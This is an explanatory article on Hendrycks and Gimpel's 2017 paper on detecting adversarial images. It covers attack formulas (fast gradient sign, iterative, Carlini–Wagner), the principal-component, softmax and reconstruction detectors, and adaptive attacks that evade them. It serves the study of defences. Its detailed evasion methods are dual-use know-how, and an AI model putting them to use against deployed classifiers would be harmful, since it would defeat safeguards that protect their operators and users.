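# Hendrycks and Gimpel's "Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images" (2017)

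## What the paper set out to do

Dan Hendrycks, at the University of Chicago, and Kevin Gimpel, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, posted the first version of *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* in August 2016. They took a much-changed version to a 2017 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The short paper is about adversarial images, which are changed slightly, usually invisibly to people, so that a neural network classifier mislabels them. Images that haven't been altered this way are called clean. Such attacks were a worry partly for practical reasons, because an attacker might get a bank's software to misread the amount on a cheque, or slip a file past a malware filter.

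The paper proposes three detectors, which are tests that score each input and flag it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. One uses the image's principal components, one uses the classifier's output probabilities, and one uses how well a decoder can reconstruct the image. Most of the main text covers the principal-component detector, and an appendix covers the other two.

In the abstract, Hendrycks and Gimpel write that adversaries trying to get past the detectors must make the image "less pathological or they will fail trying". "Pathological" means that a change fools the network while staying hard to see. By this claim, an attacker could still win, but only by altering the image more heavily. One way to test the claim is to build the best possible attack on the classifier and detector together, then check how much more distortion it needs than an attack on the classifier alone.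 Distortion is the size of the change to the image, usually measured as the Euclidean (L2) distance between the altered and clean versions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

### Making an adversarial image

A classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the desired class has a low probability. Engineers adjust the network's weights, step by step, to bring the loss down. An attacker can use the same machinery the other way round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels:

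$$\text{minimise over } x' \quad \text{loss}(x', t) + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the altered image and $t$ is a wrong class that the attacker chooses. The first term falls as the classifier gives $t$ more probability, while the second grows as $x'$ moves further from $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly used $\lambda = 0.001$ on their two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels).

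The idea of a penalty goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images. They wanted the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen class, which is hard to find exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss and searched over the weight. One of their comparisons shows that the size of a change has little to do with its effect. When they added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, the network still labelled 51% correctly, but adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation brought accuracy to zero.

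Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using only arithmetic. In a linear model, a unit multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a shift of 0.01 per pixel changes the sum by 7.84 times the average weight size, whereas random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

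Their attack, the **fast gradient sign** method, follows directly. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction that changes the loss fastest, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the same amount in one step. Aimed at a chosen wrong class, the rule is

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, t)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues instead used the version that moves the image away from the right class. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their MNIST networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method takes little compute, since it needs one gradient, but it is crude because it changes every pixel by the full amount, whether or not the attack requires it.

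The **iterative** attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and clipped the result so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that the iterative attack fooled the classifier more often than the one-step method and made much finer changes, whereas the one-step method makes the image hard for people to recognize too once $\epsilon$ is large enough.

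Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detectors on the fast gradient sign attack and an iterative attack. They picked a wrong class at random and kept an image only if the classifier gave that class a probability above 50%. They used a single step of 10/255 for fast gradient sign and repeated steps of 1/255 for the iterative attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so moving each by 10/255 gives an L2 distance of about 2.2, while their iterative images for CIFAR-10 averaged 0.43. The one-step images were bound to be easier to detect because they were changed much more.

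A third attack appeared in the same month as the first version of their paper. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out to find the smallest change that works. Their L2 attack solves

$$\text{minimise over } x' \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits. The difference inside the brackets is the lead of the strongest rival class over $t$, and it turns negative once $t$ wins. With $\kappa = 0$ the attacker gains nothing by pushing further after that, so the rest of the effort goes into shrinking the change. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ plays the opposite part to $\lambda$, because it weights the misclassification and not the distance, and the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds.

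The choice of logits over probabilities matters because the probability of the wrong class barely changes near a clean image and changes steeply further away, so no single $c$ suits the whole search. Logits change at a nearly constant rate. On CIFAR-10, with a random wrong class as the target, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time, at an average distance of 0.33. Fast gradient sign reached the target class for only 51% of images, even though Carlini and Wagner let it try different step sizes. The March 2017 version of "Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images" includes no test against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

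### What the attacker knows

A detector's score depends on how much the attacker knew about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three cases. A "zero-knowledge" adversary, or unaware attacker, fools the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place. A "perfect-knowledge" adversary knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. An attacker between these two knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector.

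An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker works after the defence "has been completely specified", so the defender can't change it in response. In practice, the attacker often just adds a penalty for a suspicious detector score to the formula above, then uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of this penalty, the loss for the wrong class and the penalty for distance.

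Most of the scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel report come from unaware attacks, but the sentence in their abstract is about adaptive ones. They support it with some adaptive attacks of their own, but these may be weak evidence, because an attack might fail only because the attacker chose a poor loss function. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Such attacks had become the standard test by then, but they were not yet standard in 2016, and Hendrycks and Gimpel deserve credit for trying any.

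### How to read the scores

A detector's accuracy depends on its threshold, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reported two measures that don't require choosing a threshold. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher detector score than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

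Suppose four clean images score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four adversarial images score 4, 6, 7 and 8. Pairing each adversarial image with each clean image gives sixteen pairs. The adversarial image has the higher score in every pair except the one where it scores 4 and the clean image scores 5, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 94%.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. In the same example, as the threshold is lowered from the top, the first three images flagged are adversarial, the fourth is clean, and the fifth is adversarial. Precision is 100% at each of the first three images and 4/5 at the fifth. Averaging the precision at the four adversarial images, a common way to compute the area, gives 95%.

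When adversarial images are rare, AUPR can be much lower than AUROC. If each clean image were replaced by a hundred with the same score, the AUROC would stay at 94%, because the chance of ranking a random adversarial image above a random clean one would not change. But catching the last adversarial image would mean flagging a hundred clean ones, so precision at that point would drop to about 4% and the AUPR would fall to 76%. Hendrycks and Gimpel give 50% as the chance level for AUPR too, which implies equal numbers of clean and adversarial images in their tests. Someone screening real uploads would presumably see a much smaller share of adversarial images, and so more false alarms than their results suggest.

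### Two versions of the paper

Detection became the paper's aim only after its first version. That version, dated 1 August 2016, was titled "Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map" and mainly proposed defending a classifier by training it on images in YUV format, which stores brightness in one channel and colour in two others, instead of the usual red, green and blue. It also used whitening, which rewrites an image in principal components and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data. Its only purpose at that stage was to make the perturbations visible to people.

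Hendrycks and Gimpel presented adversarial images as an AI safety problem and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda published in June 2016. The agenda is only loosely related to their paper, because it is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. It mentions deliberate attacks only under "Security" in a list of related problems. Its discussion of inputs unlike the training data is more closely related, since one aim there is for a system to detect when an input is too unfamiliar to judge well.

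The second version, of 23 March 2017, has the present title and no YUV defence. Whitening became the basis of the main detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed a statistic from the whitened coefficients and set a threshold on it, instead of showing people a whitened picture. They kept the whitened pictures as an illustration. All that remains of the safety framing is a phrase in the appendix, where they turn from adversarial images to "a different AI Safety goal", making networks easier to interpret.

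That goal is why both versions include a saliency map, a picture of which parts of an image affect the network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel, computed by working backwards through the layers. Variants differ in what they do at a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal back wherever the unit was active. Guided backpropagation, introduced earlier by Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, also requires the signal itself to be positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept both conditions but discarded the signal's size, sending back a 1 where both hold and a 0 elsewhere. They wanted a map that shows more detail, including which changes of colour would raise the logits. In one example, a network had labelled a desert scene as a lakeside, and the map indicated that bluer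 clouds would strengthen the mistake. They guessed that the network was treating the clouds as water. Their evidence is a handful of such maps next to the guided-backpropagation versions, and they did not measure whether the new map is more faithful to what the network computes.

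## The principal-component detector and why it failed

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Training images therefore vary a lot along principal components that describe broad patches of light and dark, and very little along those that describe fine patterns. An attacker who only wants to fool the classifier has no reason to avoid changing the image along the fine-pattern components. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on these components, and they based their main detector on this difference.

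### Turning an image into a score

To set up the detector, the defender subtracts the average training image from every training image and computes the covariance matrix $C$, which holds the covariance of every pair of pixels. The next step is to decompose it:

$$C = U \Sigma U^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal components, ordered from the most variance to the least, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances. (Hendrycks and Gimpel write the last factor as $V^{\mathsf{T}}$, the usual notation for a singular value decomposition, but for a covariance matrix $U$ and $V$ can be taken to be the same.) A new image $x$, again with the average subtracted, is then whitened:

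$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2} U^{\mathsf{T}} x, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad z_j = \frac{u_j^{\mathsf{T}} x}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}$$

Here $u_j$ is the $j$th component and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along it. Each entry $z_j$ is the image's position along $u_j$, measured in standard deviations.

The detector uses only the last part of this vector. On MNIST, it uses the 700th through 784th entries; on CIFAR-10, the 2,500th through 3,072nd; and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs taken from ImageNet, the 10,000th through 12,288th. The image's score is the variance of these entries. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't explain why they chose these starting points. Setting up the detector requires clean images but no adversarial ones.

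Suppose the tail has two directions, each with a variance of 0.0001 in the training data and so a standard deviation of 0.01. A clean image with values 0.01 and −0.01 has whitened entries 1 and −1, whose variance is 1. If an attack pushes each value outward by 0.1, the values become 0.11 and −0.11, the whitened entries become 11 and −11, and their variance rises to 121. Along a leading component with a variance of 100, the same shift of 0.1 would be only 0.01 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

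### Scores against unaware attackers

For Tiny-ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a pretrained classifier and attack code written by others, partly to reduce the chance that their own bugs had produced the result. They used the same step sizes as on the smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign, AUROC | Fast gradient sign, AUPR | Iterative, AUROC | Iterative, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
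| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On all three datasets, every fast gradient sign image had a score more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. On MNIST, the gap was more than 10 billion standard deviations, which Hendrycks and Gimpel call remarkable but don't explain.

The results for iterative attacks on photographs are weaker. An AUROC of 92.8% means the detector ranks about one in fourteen pairs of clean and adversarial images in the wrong order, and the paper doesn't give the share of attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

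### The authors' own attempt to evade it

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to make adversarial images with ordinary scores. Let $v$ be the score of the altered image, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean images. They wanted $v$ to stay within one $\sigma$ of $\mu$, so they added two terms to the attacker's loss:

$$-\log(\mu + \sigma - v) \; - \; \log(v - \mu + \sigma)$$

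These terms are logarithmic barriers. The first grows without bound as $v$ rises towards $\mu + \sigma$, and the second does the same as $v$ falls towards $\mu - \sigma$. A search that keeps the total loss small should therefore keep $v$ between these two values.

With the barriers in place, the iterative attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of the randomly chosen images. Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't run the test on Tiny-ImageNet because the borrowed code was too different from the mainstream libraries. They also thought fast gradient sign was unlikely to achieve an ordinary score, since its one large step greatly increases the variance. For this detector, this was their evidence for the abstract's sentence about adversaries who "will fail trying".

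The test was harder on the attacker than the detector would be. The detector flags an image only when its variance is too high, while the barriers also ruled out variances that were too low. The band of one standard deviation was also narrow. If the scores of clean images followed a normal distribution, about a third of them would lie outside it, and a detector with its threshold at the upper edge would flag about one clean image in six. Some of the 92% of attempts that failed on CIFAR-10 may have started with images already outside the band.

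### Border pixels

Carlini and Wagner re-examined the detector in 2017. They ran principal component analysis on MNIST, made adversarial digits with their own attack, and measured how heavily each group of images used each component:

$$S(j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| \text{PCA}(X_i)_j \big|$$

This is the average absolute coefficient on component $j$ over $N$ images. The average did not differ between clean and adversarial digits on the first components, but it differed substantially on the later ones. Carlini and Wagner agreed that the detector catches adversarial images on MNIST when the attacker is unaware of it.

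Carlini and Wagner traced the cause to the blank borders of MNIST images. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger grid, which leaves a margin. The top two rows of pixels are entirely zero 99.9% of the time, as are the two outermost columns on each side, and the bottom row is zero 99% of the time. The last principal components are concentrated on these border pixels. Together, the last 74 components hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set, and even that comes only from rounding errors. Existing attacks often changed the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits. When Carlini and Wagner looked at only the first 710 components, the difference between clean and adversarial images was much smaller.

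The empty components that Carlini and Wagner describe probably account for the 10 billion standard deviations. The detector's MNIST score uses 85 entries, from the 700th to the 784th, and 74 of them are empty components. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, which is almost zero for these. For example, a component with a variance of $10^{-30}$ has a standard deviation of $10^{-15}$. A shift of 0.04 along it, about the size of one fast gradient sign step, is forty trillion standard deviations. Programmers often prevent this by adding a small constant to the variances before dividing, but the formula in the paper doesn't include one.

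A classifier can respond to pixels that are always blank in its training data. In a network whose first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. If the pixel is always zero, training never corrects the weight, which stays near its random starting value unless some general penalty shrinks it. The gradient at these pixels can therefore be large even though they don't help with classification, and an attack that follows the gradient will change them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) has a mathematical version of this for small networks. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace, the trained network has a large gradient perpendicular to it, and the fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger that gradient is. A large gradient doesn't guarantee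 that an attack will succeed, but it makes success more likely. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) has a similar result for attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the training data, where the model is most sensitive to triggers along directions in which the data vary least.

On CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank margin, Carlini and Wagner found "no detectable difference" between adversarial and clean images. They concluded that the detector works only on MNIST.

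### Why the evasion test was misleading

Carlini and Wagner also found that they could make adversarial images by changing only the leading components, and that the detector missed them. The score depends only on the tail coefficients, so an image altered this way has exactly the same score as the clean one.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's search therefore probably missed adversarial images that existed inside the band. For any clean image that starts inside the band, an adversarial version with the same tail also lies inside it. A likely reason for the failure is that the search moved in steps of 1/255, and on MNIST even one such step on a blank border pixel sends the variance far past the barrier. Beyond that point the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so the barrier can't guide the search back. Hendrycks and Gimpel mistook the failure for a sign that ordinary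 variances are hard to achieve.

### How far the refutation goes

Much of the evidence against the detector comes from a related defence. In 2017 Arjun Nitin Bhagoji and colleagues proposed reducing each image to its first $K$ principal components and training the classifier on those alone, so that an attacker could not exploit the rest. If adversarial images depended on the last components, this should have made attacks much harder.

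Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, with $K$ between 9 and 784. Each was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The hardest to fool kept 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times the distortion needed for the one that kept all 784. But it was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images. They then projected each image onto the leading components, turned the result back into a picture, and classified it with a convolutional network. This was no more robust than the same kind of network without the projection, so attackers can evidently do well enough using only the leading components.

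Carlini and Wagner report less about Hendrycks and Gimpel's own detector. They state that images altered only in the leading components got past it, and refer to the experiments on the related defence for details. A table in the first version of their paper lists the extra distortion their attack needed to evade each detector, with 0% for this one on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They don't describe a separate measurement behind that figure.

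Their finding of no difference on CIFAR-10 doesn't directly contradict the AUROC of 92.8% either, because they used a different attack and a different statistic. Their attack needed an average L2 distance of only 0.169 to fool their undefended CIFAR-10 network, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative images averaged 0.43. They also compared average coefficients one component at a time, whereas the detector pools 573 whitened entries from a single image. Pooling can make a weak signal much easier to detect. If those entries were independent and normally distributed, the variance of a clean image's entries would typically be within about 0.06 of 1. Random shifts of half a standard deviation per entry would raise the variance to about 1.25, which is easy to detect, but would raise the average absolute coefficient by only 12%. Real images don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the detector may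 well have worked on CIFAR-10 against the attack Hendrycks and Gimpel used, though it fails against an attacker who knows about it.

### Later work on the low-ranked components

Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, found a clear signal in the last principal components of CIFAR-10. They trained an anomaly detector on only the 32 lowest-ranked coefficients of clean images, and it scored an AUROC of 88.5% over eight attacks. The same type of detector using the 32 leading coefficients scored 50%, which is chance. Adding a measure of how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image brought the score to 94.9%.

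They also worked out why the last components are the best place to look. If an attack adds a change $\Delta x$ that is independent of the image, the variance along component $i$ grows by at most a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2}{\lambda_i}$$

so the smaller $\lambda_i$ is, the more an attack of a given size can stand out. This is the toy example in general form. Some of their attacks were fairly heavy, and one could change pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main experiments also don't include an attacker who knows about the detector, so they leave Carlini and Wagner's main objection unanswered.

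The signal in the last components can be large even if most of the change to the image is elsewhere. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured where the change lies, using 10,000 images for each of twelve networks trained on small colour pictures. For each image, Mouton found a nearby point on the classifier's decision boundary and split the change needed to reach it into principal components. The leading components, which explain 70% of the variance in the data, accounted for about 1% or less of the change. The middle ones, which explain the next 29%, contributed the most per component. The lowest ones each contributed little, but there are so many that together they made up 40% to 80% of the change.

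These results support part of Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim, since the changes mostly avoid the directions in which images vary most. But random noise would also fall mainly on the lowest components, because they are the largest group. The CIFAR-10 detector also ignores everything before the 2,500th entry, so an attacker can change many of the middle components without affecting its result.

When Mouton allowed changes only along a small number of leading components, the changes became easy to see. Parts of some CIFAR-10 pictures looked blacked out, and some pictures of clothing acquired ghostly sleeves. A detector that confined attackers to so few directions might force them to make visible changes, as Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped, but their detector left thousands of directions open on photographs.

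Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) use principal components differently in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*. They add random noise to an image's coefficients on the last components, reconstruct the image and classify it again. If the label changes in any of several tries, they flag the image, on the theory that adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary. They acknowledge that random noise may not push an image in the right direction to cross the boundary. An attacker could presumably make a crossing less likely by aiming for a more confident misclassification.

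In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2020), Jere, Herbig and colleagues compute components within each picture, treating its rows as the data, so their results are only loosely comparable to Hendrycks and Gimpel's. They rebuild the picture from fewer and fewer components until the classifier's answer changes. Using that point and the classifier's confidence there, they separated adversarial from clean ImageNet pictures with 93.36% accuracy, even when the attack and the network differed from those used to train the detector. The attackers knew the classifier but were not trying to evade the detector.

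Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, returned to the idea of classifying images from a reduced set of components. For a linear classifier with weights $u$ on top of a projection $W$, they prove that no change with an L2 size below

$$\frac{m(x)}{\lVert W^{\mathsf{T}} u \rVert_2}$$

can alter the answer, where $m(x)$ is the margin by which the classifier prefers its current answer. With ordinary principal components, the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have length one, so the denominator is just the length of $u$. Dropping components therefore gives no automatic protection, which fits what Carlini and Wagner found. Steunou and colleagues had more success with sparse components, each of which uses only a few pixels. On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, classifiers built on these lost accuracy more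 slowly under strong attacks than classifiers built on ordinary components.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adversarial images must stand out in any particular set of components. The researchers adjusted many samples of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network assigned each one to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread across, using a measure that equals the full number of dimensions when the variance is the same in every direction. Real images of a class scored about 10, while the generated images scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. If a network's classes extend in nearly every direction, an attacker who has to avoid a few hundred directions still has many others to use.

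## The softmax and reconstruction detectors and their origin in anomaly detection

The paper's softmax and reconstruction detectors both have close counterparts in Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper addresses a different problem, which is how to tell when a classifier is likely to be wrong on inputs that nobody designed to fool it. It covers ordinary mistakes and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph given to a network that reads digits. A footnote leaves adversarial images to *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*.

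### The softmax baseline

Their score is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer, with the sign reversed so that a higher score is more suspicious:

$$s(x) = -\max_c \, p_c(x)$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) requires no extra training, since every softmax classifier already computes it. On CIFAR-10, it separated wrongly classified test images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs were similar to the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC on blog posts was only 61%.

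Softmax probabilities are misleading at face value. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so with two classes, a logit 5 higher than the other gives a probability of 99.3%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. The score still distinguished this noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

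Hendrycks and Gimpel also built an "abnormality module". They attached a decoder, a network that rebuilds the input from the classifier's internal activations, and trained it together with the classifier on normal data. Then they froze both and trained a few more layers to distinguish clean inputs from noisy ones, partly using the squared difference between each input and its reconstruction. This raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100% on MNIST and from 80% to 97% on a speech task, even though the speech test used different background noises from training. The speech classifier made hardly more errors on noisy recordings than on clean ones, so its confidence did little to distinguish the two, but the reconstruction still helped.

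### The softmax detector

To detect adversarial images, Hendrycks and Gimpel used either the maximum probability or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the softmax distribution $p$ from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $k$ classes the same probability:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{1/k}$$

The divergence is zero when all classes are equally likely and $\log k$ when one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms, the maximum for ten classes is about 2.30. If one class has probability 0.99 and the other nine share the rest evenly, the divergence is $0.99 \ln 9.9 + 0.01 \ln 0.0111$, or about 2.22. If the top class has only 0.50 and the others still share the rest evenly, it is $0.5 \ln 5 + 0.5 \ln 0.556$, or about 0.51. A detector that flags low values would easily separate these two cases.

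Adversarial images were easy to catch this way partly because Hendrycks and Gimpel stopped their attack when the wrong class had a probability of around 50%, whereas the predicted class of a clean image usually has a much higher probability. An attack that continued past that point would remove this difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't give an AUROC for the detector, but they did test how much an attacker must give up to evade it.

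For that test, Hendrycks and Gimpel took correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and required the KL divergence of each altered version to be within a radius $r$ of the average for clean images. They enforced this with the same kind of logarithmic barriers as in their principal-component test, and allowed 1,000 steps of 1/255. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the divergence among clean images.

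| Allowed distance from the clean average | Average L2 distortion | Creation success |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 100% |
| $\sigma$ | 1.38 | 83% |
| $\sigma/2$ | 1.08 | 63% |
| $\sigma/4$ | 2.82 | 70% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that image quality must decline if the attacker wants a typical softmax distribution. Every limit raised the distortion, by a factor of 2.5 to 6.6. A distortion of 0.43, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is a typical change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per value, and a distortion of 2.82 is about 13. The larger change may well be visible, but it would rarely hide what the picture shows.

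However, the figures don't change consistently with the limit. Any image that satisfies the $\sigma/4$ limit also satisfies the $\sigma/2$ limit, so a perfect search on the same images would succeed at least as often with the looser limit. Instead, the success rate was 63% with the looser limit and 70% with the tighter one. The fall in distortion from 1.38 to 1.08 might come from averaging over fewer, easier images, but that can't explain the success rates. Either the samples were small or different, or the search missed images that existed. Either way, the table doesn't reliably show the smallest distortion an attacker needs.

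A rough calculation suggests that an attack could evade a detector looking for low confidence with less distortion than in any of the constrained runs. If networks are nearly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, logits change at a roughly constant rate as an attack proceeds. Giving the wrong class the same lead that the right class had at the start would then take about twice the distortion needed to make their logits equal, or around 0.9 in this experiment. The barriers also ruled out images with unusually high confidence, which such a detector would let through.

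Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge in their discussion that this detector "can already be bypassed", but they argue that it is still useful because bypassing it requires extra distortion.

### The reconstruction detector

The last detector uses an MNIST classifier with a decoder attached. The image passes through a bottleneck of ten neurons, and the decoder also receives the classifier's ten logits. The score is the average difference between the image and its reconstruction.

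Ten numbers are too few to encode every pixel of a handwritten digit, so training encourages the decoder to take the digit's identity from the logits and use the bottleneck for details such as slant and thickness. An attack that makes the classifier label a 4 as a 9 changes the logits a lot but the pixels very little. The decoder then receives the details of one digit with the label of another, and its output matches neither. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's printed examples, the reconstructions of adversarial digits look wrong.

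The reconstruction detector reached an AUROC of 96.2% and an AUPR of 96.6%. For this experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel raised the penalty on distance a thousandfold, to $\lambda = 1$. This pushes the attack towards smaller changes, so the result probably doesn't depend on crude alterations. But they tested the detector only on MNIST and report no attempt to evade it. An attacker who knows the decoder can compute the gradient of the reconstruction error just as easily as the gradient of the classification loss, and reduce both together.

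### What adaptive attacks did to its successors

Meng and Chen (2017) based a larger defence, *MagNet*, on reconstruction error. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on clean images only. It doesn't receive the classifier's logits, so a wrong label can't affect its reconstruction. They instead assumed that natural images occupy a small region of image space and that the autoencoder reconstructs images outside it poorly. They also compared the classifier's softmax distribution for an image with that for its reconstruction, which combines the two ideas in Hendrycks and Gimpel's appendix. They replaced images that passed these tests with their reconstructions before classification.

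MagNet handled over 99% of adversarial MNIST images correctly for nine of the ten attacks tried when the attackers didn't know about the defence. Meng and Chen acknowledged that performance "degraded sharply" once the attacker knew MagNet's parameters. They therefore trained many autoencoders and picked one at random, so that the attacker wouldn't know which was in use.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past this too. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would fool every resulting copy of the defence at once, adding a penalty whenever a detector's score exceeded its threshold. These images fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. So MagNet made attackers change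 the image more, as Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped their own detectors would, but 0.45 is about the distortion of their unconstrained CIFAR-10 images.

Reconstruction from the predicted label worked better in capsule networks, which group neurons into capsules that each output a list of numbers. The final layer has one capsule per class. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, passed only the winning class's capsule to the decoder and set the rest to zero, which makes the reconstruction depend more on the label than adding logits does. When they altered a 6 and a 9 so that the network classified both as 1, both reconstructions looked more like a 1.

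In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested the method at greater length. They set the threshold to flag 5% of clean images, then measured the share of all attempts that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. On MNIST, when attackers didn't know about the detector and aimed for a chosen class, this undetected rate was 0% for fast gradient sign and two iterative attacks, and 2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack rose to 19% when any wrong class counted as a success.

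They then designed an adaptive attack that alternates between a step towards misclassification and a step that lowers the reconstruction error. The table gives the attack's undetected rates for the capsule network and for a convolutional network with a plain decoder, which is closer to Hendrycks and Gimpel's design. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

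| Dataset | Capsule, chosen wrong class | Capsule, any wrong class | Plain decoder, chosen wrong class | Plain decoder, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.7% | 37.9% | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29.8% | 75.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 79.2% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The plain decoder offered little protection, and the capsule version failed on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. But Qin and colleagues point out that many of the SVHN images that got past the capsule network had come to resemble the target digit. If a person would also read the altered image as that digit, it isn't adversarial in the usual sense. This result is the closest any of these systems came to the outcome Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted. Qin and colleagues doubted that it would extend to complex photographs, where two pictures of the same thing can be far apart in L2 distance and much of the image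 is background.

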